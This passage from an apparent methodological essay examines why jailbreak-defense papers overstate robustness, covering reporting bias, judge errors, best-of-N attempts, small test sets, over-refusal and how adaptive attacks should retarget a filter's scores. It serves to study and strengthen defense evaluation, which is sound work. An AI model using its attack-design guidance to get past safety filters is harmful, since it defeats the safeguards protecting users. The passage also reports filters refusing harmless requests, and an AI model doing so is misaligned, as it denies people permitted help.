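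In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. By their count, the share of negative trials that companies reported openly had risen from 11% to 47%. The average effect was exaggerated by 0.05 on a standardized scale, down from 0.10. In between, medical journals and the US government had introduced rules on registering trials and reporting results. The comparison can't prove that the rules caused the improvement, especially because the newer trials were also about three times as large.

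Jailbreak defenses have no equivalent of the FDA's files, but researchers once uncovered hidden tests elsewhere in AI. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private versions from Meta leading up to one release. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on the site.) The researchers could identify these versions because the models competed on a public site. Outsiders have no such way to count the versions of a filter that a team tests on its own computers.

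### Why the usual statistical tests do not help

Medical reviewers who lack a full list of trials often look for signs of missing ones in the published results. One method is the funnel plot, which shows each study as a point, with its effect on one axis and its size or precision on the other. Small studies scatter widely by chance and large ones cluster near the true effect, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If researchers did not publish small studies with disappointing results, one side of the funnel's wide end will be empty.

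A funnel plot can reveal publication bias only if the studies estimate roughly the same thing and differ in size. Defense papers test different defenses against different attacks, and many use the same few sets of harmful requests, so their sample sizes don't vary much. Even in medicine, a funnel plot can miss a large bias. The funnel plots in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* show no visible asymmetry for the published trials of 12 antidepressants, although the FDA's files had already revealed the bias.

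Other tests use p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment did nothing, and journals have traditionally favored results with p-values below 0.05. A cluster of published values just under 0.05 suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until the values fell below that threshold. Many defense papers give no p-values. The filter team's drop from 60 successes to two would give a p-value far below one in a trillion. That calculation would be correct even if the team had chosen weak attacks, because a p-value measures only how easily chance could explain the result.

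Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried a more ambitious correction. They started from the finding that, in papers that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders, larger studies reported lower accuracy, even though more data should make a model better, or at least no worse. They explain the pattern with two biases that shrink as studies grow. One is overfitting, in which developers adjust a model to the quirks of their test data. The other is publication bias, which inflates reported accuracy more in small studies because their results vary more by chance.

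Their model treats the accuracy that a team observes as

*A* + *αn*^*β* + *w*

where *n* is the sample size and *A* is the accuracy that models in the field would approach with unlimited data. Because *α* and *β* are both negative, the middle term lowers accuracy in small studies and fades as *n* grows. The last term, *w*, is random error whose average is above zero because of overfitting. Both its average and its spread shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. The team publishes only if the total is above some threshold. By fitting this model to the published results, Saidi and colleagues estimate what the accuracies would look like without the two biases.

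The method recovered the right answer in simulations. For real papers, its estimates of *A* were compared with the results of large studies published later. It estimated 88% (range 84% to 96%) for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, and a later study with a sample size of 85,721 reported 91%. The later result for schizophrenia also fell within the estimated range. For autism, however, the method estimated 87% (range 80% to 93%), but the later study found 75%.

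Saidi and colleagues use large studies as a guide to the truth, which assumes that both biases shrink as sample size grows. That assumption fails for jailbreak defenses because an attack too weak to beat a filter on 100 requests is also too weak on 10,000, so the larger test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

### How far luck and omission can go

A simple example shows the effect of luck. A team builds ten variants of a filter, each with a true rate of letting through 20% of attacked requests, and tests each one on 100 requests. On average, 20 requests get through, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. The lowest of ten independent results averages about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, or about 14. If the team publishes its best variant, it will typically report about 14% instead of the true 20%. The arithmetic is the same if ten teams build one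 filter each and only the team with the best result publishes.

Testing 100 variants instead of ten lowers the expected best result only to about 11%. A team would need to test about 15 million variants, on average, to get 2% or less from a filter with a true rate of 20%. The invented 2% is much more likely to come from a filter with a true rate of 5%, since the best result from ten such filters would be about 2%.

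The calculation probably overstates the effect of simple selection. If the team tests all ten variants on the same requests, their results will tend to rise and fall together, so the best result will owe less to chance. And if some variants really are better, part of the best result's advantage is real. But the calculation leaves out overfitting. A team that adjusts its filter after each look at the same 100 requests could reach zero on those requests and do much worse on new ones.

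In many of the retests described earlier, the ASR rose from near zero to over 90%, which is too large a gap to come from picking the luckiest of ten results.

Leaving out attacks could make a defense look much stronger than it is. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the attack success rate ranged from 0% for six of the attacks to 94% for another. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B looked the strongest, with an average of 9%, and half the attacks never succeeded against it. Yet one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%. Without those two, the average would drop to about 5% and readers would not see that the model had a serious weakness.

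Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, showed that falsely reporting a new algorithm's merits becomes easier as the number of available datasets grows. Falsely reporting a jailbreak defense's merits should likewise become easier as the number of available attacks grows, and the survey by Mia and colleagues lists 116.

The gaps are too large to be luck, but designers could have run the successful attacks and left out the results. More likely, they never ran those attacks. The attacks that designers openly list as their full testing are often weak, and in many of the retests, the successful attack was one that the retesters had built or tuned for that particular defense. The designers could have left out such an attack only if they had first built one themselves.

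### The nearest measured case in machine learning

Researchers have counted both weak comparisons and missing negative results in one area of machine learning, the solving of partial differential equations that describe how fluids move. Computers usually solve these equations with numerical methods refined over decades. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every paper that compared the speed of machine learning with that of standard methods on fluid-related equations. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning was faster.

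McGreivy and Hakim checked whether each of the 76 papers had compared machine learning fairly with a standard method. The two methods had to be equally accurate or take equal time, because any method can be made faster by making it less accurate. The standard method also had to be efficient for the problem. In 60 papers (79%), the comparison failed at least one of these conditions. They then redid the comparison for ten papers with a stronger standard method, which beat machine learning in seven. One claimed speedup of about 1,000 times shrank to seven times, and another became a tenfold slowdown.

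They also took a random sample of papers from the field. Among the 232 whose abstracts mentioned good or bad experimental results, 220 (94.8%) mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones. This alone doesn't prove that anyone hid bad results, because machine learning might really have outperformed the alternatives nearly every time.

McGreivy and Hakim found better evidence in a group of papers whose unreported result they already knew. These papers used physics-informed neural networks, a popular way of solving partial differential equations that specialists know is slower than standard methods. McGreivy and Hakim compared 60 of them with the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard methods. Of the papers claiming a win, 80% compared speed or amount of computation in the abstract. Of the papers using the slower method, 8% did so in the abstract, and only 12%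 did so anywhere. Researchers using this method rarely reported a comparison they expected to lose, although some may never have measured it. McGreivy and Hakim say this is evidence of reporting bias, not proof.

The same method might work for jailbreak defenses. Someone could pick an attack known to defeat a whole class of defenses and count how many later papers on that class report it.

A new method in fluid mechanics looks good when it is compared with a weak baseline, and a jailbreak defense looks good when it is tested against a weak attack. But the percentages from fluid mechanics don't apply to jailbreak defenses. A researcher in fluid mechanics can usually find a strong standard method to compare against, whereas a strong attack on a new defense may not exist until someone builds it. If anything, this would make weak testing more common for jailbreak defenses, but that is a guess.

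According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven papers claiming that reinforcement learning had improved language models' reasoning. They couldn't find the improvements, because the papers had listed scores for the original models that were well below those reported elsewhere.

### What a survey of security papers found

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers centered on language models from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, such as test data leaking into training data or conclusions about large models drawn from small ones. Every paper had at least one pitfall. Authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers considered present or likely.

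The most common pitfall was failing to identify the exact version of the model, which the reviewers found in 73.6% of the papers. The team ran the same 16 kinds of jailbreak attack, 1,000 attempts in all, on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack success rate was 4.6% on one and 16.1% on the other. A retest of a defense could therefore get a different number just because the model had changed, even if the original test was sound.

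*Chasing Shadows* found at least one of the nine pitfalls in every one of the 72 papers it reviewed. This is good evidence that the field tests carelessly in general, but it doesn't measure how many defense claims are wrong. About half of the papers use language models for tasks such as finding bugs in code, and have nothing to do with defending the models. None of the pitfalls is a missing adaptive attack, an attack that researchers ran and didn't report, or a failed study that was never published. Some pitfalls are also hard to avoid, for example when a company won't disclose its training data. The finding therefore can't help divide the gap between the three explanations.

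### Why attack results reproduce and defense claims do not

Before running their 30 attacks on ten models, Fang and colleagues checked that their versions matched the originals. AI agents read each paper, wrote code for the attack, and tested it under conditions as close as possible to the paper's own. The new attack success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but this average is small partly because larger differences cancel out. Individual results typically differed by 5.7 points, and ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above.

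Some of the agreement between the reproduced and published rates comes from the method. When a reproduction came out more than ten points too low, a second agent looked for mistakes and tried to fix them, but it didn't do this for reproductions that came out too high. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, this extra step cut the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the overall average would probably have been one to two points below the published rates, which is still close.

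The choice of papers matters too. Fang and colleagues considered only attacks with reported results on one of two standard sets of requests, and they reproduced one setting from each paper's main results. An attack that failed on three other models would pass this check if the paper left those models out.

Even so, the result is mild evidence that jailbreak researchers accurately report the tests they choose to publish. People who invent attacks also have reasons to exaggerate, but their numbers mostly held up.

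That is compatible with the failure of so many defenses, because attack and defense papers make different kinds of claim. An attack paper needs only to show that something works at least once under stated conditions, while defensive claims are, as Zhang puts it, "implicitly universal". Someone who reran the invented team's five attacks on the filter might well reproduce the 2% figure, and a sixth attack could still get through 90% of the time.

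Nobody has done a comparable check of whether published jailbreak defenses give the same numbers when other people rerun the original tests. For image classifiers, *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) describes a search for defenses that an AI system could practice attacking. The search found 211 suitable papers with public code, and the researchers could reproduce 46 of them. Failing to reproduce a result doesn't show that it's false, but it means retesters choose from a small and perhaps unusual minority of defenses.

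### The case for honest tests of narrow claims

None of this requires anyone to have behaved badly. A team that writes "our filter cuts the success of these five published attacks from 60% to 2%" may be right. Its threat model is an attacker who copies known jailbreaks from the internet, as many real attackers probably do. A retester who spends days adapting an attack to the filter is testing a different claim. The fault, if there is one, may be only that the team wrote "jailbreaks" instead of "these five attacks" in the abstract.

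Strong attacks are also expensive. Nasr and colleagues write that human testing is costly at scale, and that existing automated attacks are slow, need a lot of tuning, and regularly do worse than skilled people. So a team could run the best-known automated attack in good faith, spend a lot on computing, and still learn little about its defense. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicted that the high cost would discourage outsiders from retesting language model defenses as they had retested image classifier defenses. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses later that year, but with the backing of several large AI companies.

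With images, researchers can limit the attacker to changes of a certain size and then search within that limit. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) points out that nobody has a good way to set such limits for text, so designers can't know what a thorough test would have to include. This would help explain why the original tests of some defenses overestimated their robustness.

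These arguments explain a good deal, but the resources needed for strong testing are a weaker excuse in some cases than in others. Many of the successful searches by Nasr and colleagues took fewer than 50 queries. Methods in which one language model repeatedly revises a jailbreak aimed at another have been public since late 2023, before Circuit Breakers and StruQ came out. Ready-made attacks were enough to expose DERTA's weakness. The main requirement is often an expert's time, and a team that lacks it can still limit its claim to the attacks it ran. Most of the retests would not have contradicted such a claim.

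## Measuring attack success so that a low number means something

A team that claims only to have stopped five named attacks can still be wrong about those five. To measure an attack success rate (ASR), the team must choose what counts as a success, which requests to use and how many, who or what judges the replies, how many tries the attacker gets and how to configure the model. Any of these choices can lower the ASR without making the model safer, even when the attacks are strong enough. The next section covers attack strength.

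### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability has no definite value until researchers specify which replies count as successes, what population of harmful requests the test set represents, what the attacker knows and can do, and how to combine several tries at a request into one result. The judge and the test set are only stand-ins for the success criterion and the population of requests.

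Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs can be compared if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that it makes sense to compare the quantities being estimated. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this condition, however many patients take part. *Measurement validity* means that each ASR accurately measures what it is supposed to measure. An ASR scored by a judge that misses half the harmful replies fails this condition.

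One of their examples of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. The paper reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies to each request and sent the most harmful-looking one to the judge, while GCG sampled only one. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time. The two figures therefore don't show which attack is better.

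A similar mismatch could make a defense look more effective than it is. Suppose the team with the invented filter allowed 50 tries per request when it measured the 60% and one try when it measured the 2%. Much of the drop could then come from allowing fewer tries.

### What counts as success

A lenient criterion for attack success counts any reply that isn't a refusal, while a strict one counts only replies that would help someone do harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that attack language models to find their weaknesses. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or let the judge decide what was harmful.

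*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the criterion for success matters. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each reply a risk score. The third method used a language model, Qwen3-30B, with instructions from an existing scoring system, StrongREJECT. The model checked whether each reply was a refusal and rated how specific and convincing it was.

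| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception, a fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks when keyword matching scored the replies and the least successful when the language model did. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

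A lenient criterion can therefore make a defense look more effective than it is by inflating the ASR measured without the defense. Against the translation attacks, a filter that replaced every reply with a stock refusal would cut the keyword-matching ASR from 96% to zero. But the language model judged that only 2.7% of requests had drawn a harmful answer without the filter.

The 2.7% may not be the true rate either, because Nguyen and colleagues did not check the language model's verdicts against human labels. The classifier was stricter than the language model on two of the three attacks in the table, so no judge was consistently the strictest.

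Wan and colleagues attacked two Llama models with GCG and had eight judges score the same replies. The ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across the judges and models. Based on one researcher's labels, it was 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The result also depended on the cutoff. One judge rated replies from 1 to 5, and its ASR was 4.6% when a rating of 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 did. The invented filter's 2% is in this range, where changing the judge or the cutoff can easily double or halve the result.

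Evaluators also have to decide whether a reply that obeys the request but wouldn't work counts as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues counted instructions for weapons or hacking even if the steps were faulty, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. They didn't count an absurd story about pirates, though two of the automated judges had flagged it as violent. Another team could reasonably choose a different standard, as long as it applies the same one with and without the defense.

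### Which requests the team tests

Some requests in "harmful" test sets are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests. The undefended models in the original study answered them 31% to 52% of the time without any jailbreak. The set includes requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Its categories came from the usage policies of AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests in the political category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not violate it in two, and be borderline in seven.

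Harmless questions in a jailbreak test set raise the attack success rate of an undefended model. A filter that blocks them gets credit for stopping attacks, although the same refusals would count against it in a test of over-refusal.

A team can also make its defense look better by training it on requests that resemble the test. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious form of this problem. Test sets often supply a target opening for each request, nearly always beginning "Sure, here", and many automated attacks search for input that makes the model start its reply that way. If training has taught the model to avoid those words, such attacks will work less well even when the model would comply in other words. R2D2, a defense trained against GCG, held up fairly well against other attacks that aimed for the supplied opening but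 remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt aimed at another.

Beyer and colleagues recommend that each test set come with separate requests for training and testing. They also recommend using the full set for main claims, because researchers often test on a subset without explaining how they chose it.

### How a judge's errors change the result

Two error rates determine how far a judge distorts the ASR. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge correctly calls successful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly calls successful. On average,

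observed ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

Suppose the true attack success rate (ASR) is 30%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The observed ASR will be 0.90 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 30.5%, which is nearly right. Now suppose a defense changes how the model writes but stops no attacks, and the judge recognizes only 50% of the successful ones. The observed ASR falls to 0.50 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 18.5%, so the defense seems to have stopped about two-fifths of the successful attacks.

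Checking a judge's overall accuracy won't reveal whether its errors make one system look more vulnerable than another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems, and attacks on both actually succeed half the time. The measured success rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

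Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured such mistakes on 596 replies that people had already labeled. A classifier built for the purpose found 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose language models were right 81% to 94% of the time when they flagged a reply, but they found only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful ones. If the filter team had used the worst of these judges, and it had made errors at the same rates on their replies, a true ASR of about 26% would have been measured as 2%. Gao didn't tune the language models' instructions, so better instructions might help.

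When Gao put a sentence of refusal in front of unchanged harmful text, the three language-model judges missed between 39% and 88% of the harmful responses they had previously caught. The classifier missed 0.4%. A defense that taught a model to apologize and then comply could therefore look very effective if one of these language models scored it.

The type of attack can also matter. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o caught every harmful reply produced by automated attacks but missed some that people obtained through conversation.

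*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results. Human labelers agreed with one automated judge on only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies it had called harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip would be.

That result applies to difficult cases, because the sample excluded every reply the first judge had called safe, including the plain refusals that almost any judge would get right. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges rejected 918 of 1,040 replies and accepted ten, so they disagreed about only 112. But when a team reports an ASR of 2%, a few disputed replies can account for most of it.

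Judges' errors can also make a defense look worse than it is. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges wrongly flag replies from models with Circuit Breakers more often than replies from ordinary models. They also compared two popular judges on more than five million replies and found that the gap between the resulting attack success rates varied by up to 25 percentage points across attacks and 24 across models.

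In one example, switching from an automated judge to human labels changed the conclusion. The automated judge found that OpenAI's o1 resisted jailbreaks significantly more often than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about 87.5% versus 79%). When people labeled the replies, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*JailbreakBench* (2024), a standard test set, uses a judge chosen partly because it rarely flags harmless replies, although this may make every attack look less successful. That choice is cautious when a researcher claims that an attack works, but it makes a claim that a defense works easier to support.

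If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the result by rearranging the formula:

true ASR = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example above, (18.5% − 5%) / (50% − 5%) gives the correct 30%. The team has to measure the error rates on replies from the defended model, and people have to label some of the replies the judge marked safe as well as those it flagged. Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the observed ASR by the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This removes false alarms but can't restore the successes the judge missed, which are the greater danger in a claim about a defense. The share also depends on how common harmful replies are. They made up about 45% of Gao's sample, so a share measured there would not apply to a test where only 2% are harmful.

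For a test with 100 replies, it is easier to have people read them all. They should compare each reply with the original harmful request, because *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong et al., 2025) found that the attack success rate for identical replies changes with the description of the harmful behavior given to the judge.

### How many tries the attacker gets

If each try at a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is

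1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 2% chance per try, this gives the earlier figure of about 64% after 50 tries. If the same two requests always succeed, the ASR stays at 2%. As long as the tries are independent, any other set of probabilities that averages 2% gives an ASR between these two figures.

The total number of successes can't distinguish the two extremes. With 50 tries at each of 100 requests, both produce about 100 successes in 5,000 replies. The team needs to know how many successes each request had:

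| Successes in 50 tries | Requests, if each has a 2% chance per try | Requests, if the same two always succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 36 | 98 |
| 1 | about 37 | 0 |
| 2 | about 19 | 0 |
| 3 to 49 | about 8 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 2 |

Even repeating the original test once would help. If every request had an independent 2% chance of succeeding, the two that succeeded the first time would both succeed again in only one of every 2,500 repeats, on average.

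Real requests usually fall between these extremes. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyzed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this probability across requests usually shrinks much more slowly, because the requests that have not yet succeeded mostly have a tiny chance of success per attempt.

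Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to predict the results of longer attacks. They assume that the requests' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from *n* tries per request. They then predict the ASR after a larger number of tries, *N*:

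ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

Here *α* describes the shape of the distribution near zero, and is smaller when more of the requests are nearly impossible to break. For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and *α* is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000. In their tests, predictions from 100 tries differed from the actual ASR at 1,000 by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack did worse than another with a single try but better with 15, so testing at only one number of tries can be misleading about which attack a defense most needs to stop.

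Trying each harmful request only once can make a model look safer than it is. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak and judged the replies by keyword matching, a classifier and a language model. With one try each, no request succeeded according to any of the three. With 100 tries each, the attack success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language model. One of the researchers read the replies and informally put the rate at about 42%. The repeated tries revealed a real weakness, but keyword matching also counted incoherent replies as successes.

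More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes, independently each time, will report success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 tries each, even if no attack worked. A person should therefore read the replies that the judge counts as successes.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied judges that give inconsistent verdicts. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge labeled it harmful ten times in a row. This reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single judgment. The drop disappeared when they removed randomness from the judge's output by setting its temperature to zero. Some of these results come from only ten requests, so the exact figures are uncertain.

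A defense paper should not require an attack to succeed several times before counting it as a success, because an attacker who wants dangerous instructions needs to get them only once. It is reasonable, though, to ask the judge several times if its verdicts are inconsistent.

### How the team configures the model and the attack

Small differences in software can change the ASR substantially. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 requests, varying details such as the template that formats the conversation and the model's numerical precision. Across configurations a careful researcher might choose, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, reduced it to 47%. Chance may explain part of the 14-point range, since each figure comes from only 100 requests.

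In another test, on Llama 2, the attack succeeded 91% of the time when the code allowed for an invisible space that the model puts at the start of its replies, and 63% of the time when it didn't. In a defense paper, the drop caused by a bug like this would look like robustness. The filter team should therefore measure the 60% and the 2% with the same settings, changing only the filter.

Researchers also commonly test the model with it always choosing the most probable next token, so that it gives the same reply each time it sees a prompt. Commercial chatbots usually choose with some randomness. A prompt that gets a safe reply in the test may therefore still get a harmful one from a real chatbot some of the time. Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several replies under realistic settings.

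The attack has settings of its own. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack that teaches the model a cipher and then sends the request in code. They tried 36 combinations of settings on 100 requests:

| Target model | Average over settings | Best single setting | Requests broken by at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% |
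| Mistral 7B | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 17% | 43% |

A defense team with results like those for Mistral could truthfully report an attack success rate of 16%, 81% or 100%. The gap was smaller for PAIR, which was tested with three prompt templates. The best template succeeded on 69% of requests against Mistral, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%.

Maple and colleagues want papers to report all three kinds of figure. Some of the difference between the last two columns may come from repetition, since an attacker who tries 36 settings also gets 36 tries. To see how much the variety of settings adds, researchers would have to give the best single setting 36 tries as well.

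### How many requests are enough

If an attack succeeds on two of 100 requests, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the result does not show that the true rate is close to 2%. If the true rate were 7%, a test of 100 requests would produce two or fewer successes only about 2.5% of the time.

| Result | ASR | Exact 95% interval |
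|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 2 of 100 | 2% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 10 of 500 | 2% | 1.0% to 3.6% |

Beyer and colleagues report that common test sets contain 100 to 500 requests, that some papers use as few as 40, and that few papers report any uncertainty. They acknowledge that small tests take fewer resources and can be enough to reveal a large effect. For example, an attack that succeeds on 45 of 50 requests has clearly broken the defense.

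Small tests are much weaker support for a claim that almost nothing gets through, or that one good defense is better than another. If one filter let through two of 100 requests and a rival let through five of another 100, the first would seem to have less than half the failure rate. But more than 40% of the time, two equally good filters would differ by at least that much by chance.

A team that tries each of 100 requests 50 times has 5,000 replies but still only 100 requests. If it treats the replies as 5,000 independent tests, the confidence interval for the attack success rate can be far too narrow, especially when a few requests account for most of the successes.

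Even a correct confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of requests. It doesn't account for a judge that misses harmful replies, requests that resemble the training data, or attacks that were too weak.

### What the defense does to harmless requests

A model that refuses every request, or can no longer understand requests, has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Hong and colleagues found that a low ASR can mean that a model failed to carry out the rewritten request rather than that it was safer. A defense that garbles its input might lower the ASR this way while making the model worse at everything else. A team testing a defense therefore has to measure over-refusal and general usefulness alongside the ASR.

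Beyer and colleagues found that defense papers often report scores on general ability tests but leave out tests of over-refusal. A filter may let every mathematics question through and still block harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts, includes questions such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop. These tests take little compute because each prompt needs only one reply, so a team with enough compute to attack only 100 requests can still test thousands of harmless ones.

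The harmless requests must also be clearly harmless. Beyer and colleagues criticize a larger test set that includes a request for help writing an email that looks like a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. A model that refuses this request may be following its developer's rules.

Even a low rate of over-refusal can affect many people. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a filter refuses 1% of the harmless ones, it will refuse about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it could stop.

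Many filters give each reply a score and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more replies to harmless requests. A team could measure the attack success rate at a strict threshold and over-refusal at a lenient one. Both figures would be accurate, but no single threshold would achieve both.

*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) avoids this by combining the two measures. Its researchers had people identify the successful jailbreaks, then set the threshold just low enough for the filter to catch all of them and measured the share of ordinary requests it would refuse. They considered the filter broken if that share was above 5%. A filter that gave even one successful jailbreak a score of zero would have to refuse everything.

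Suppose the hypothetical filter refuses 1% of harmless requests at the threshold that produced the 2% attack success rate, but would have to refuse 30% to catch the last two jailbreaks. By this standard, the filter is broken. The standard is too strict for a filter meant only to reduce successful attacks, but it is fair if the filter's makers claim that it stops them all.

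## Choosing the attacks for an adaptive test

Even a carefully measured attack success rate (ASR) means little if the attacks were weak. Adaptive tests are the usual remedy, but they can use weak attacks too. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 defenses, mostly for image classifiers, nearly all of which their designers had already tested adaptively. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without working out how to change it for the new one.

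### Building the test

The team should write the threat model first, because it determines which attacks are fair. If the claim for the invented filter covers only attackers who see nothing but the model's replies, an attack that reads the filter's internal scores falls outside the claim, though the team may still run one to look for weaknesses. Kerckhoffs' principle rules out assuming that the attacker doesn't know the filter exists. Carlini and Wagner tested image detectors against such an attacker, but only because they wanted to show that some detectors failed even then. Carlini and colleagues write that the two now regret not making this purpose explicit, and they ask others not to cite the test to justify assuming such a weak attacker.

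Each attack also has to work on the undefended model. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, ran 19 attacks on six models and compared each one with repeating the plain harmful request the same number of times. They dropped three well-known attacks that assign the model a persona. These never succeeded against GPT-4o in five tries per request, while the plain requests succeeded 7% of the time. A team that tested its filter on GPT-4o with only those three attacks would get a perfect score even if the filter did nothing.

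An attack that works on one model may not work on another. One of the 19 attacks succeeded on every request against Llama 3 but only 2% of them against Llama 2. If the team has invented a new attack, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying it on a defense that others have already broken, or on a model with a deliberate flaw.

The next step is to work out what the defense relies on. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code and formed guesses about why the defense might fail. Complicated defenses often depended on one or two components, and attacks on those components were simpler and stronger than attacks on everything at once. The invented filter blocks replies that score above a threshold, so it relies on harmful replies getting high scores. The attacker should therefore look for harmful replies that would score below the threshold.

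The team then changes the attack's objective, the number that an automated search tries to improve. For GCG, this is the probability that the model starts its reply with chosen words such as "Sure, here is". That objective ignores the filter, so the search can keep finding replies that the filter blocks. The new objective has to cover the whole defended system and track real success. If it rewarded only a low filter score, a harmless reply would satisfy it, and even a perfect search could fail. Tramèr and colleagues found this fault in many of the original tests.

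Once the attack has the right objective, the team raises its budget until the success rate levels off. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of search rounds and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. They also recommend using different kinds of attacks, because a second attack nearly identical to the first adds little. An attack that the designers used to train the defense is a poor test on its own.

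Human testers come next, because they find attacks that automated searches miss, as they did in the 12-defense retest. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend some time attacking their own defense by hand, since designers are often best placed to see its weaknesses. They also recommend releasing the code and giving outsiders an easy way to try the defense. Companies that hire human testers should tell them how the defense works.

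Finally, the team reports every attack it tried, including the ones that failed, with the settings and budget for each. Tramèr and colleagues observe that papers on breaking defenses usually show only the final, successful attack. Readers don't learn how the attackers found it or what they tried first, which may be why later designers copy the attack instead of the method used to find it. The team can choose some attacks in advance, but others will depend on what it learns during testing.

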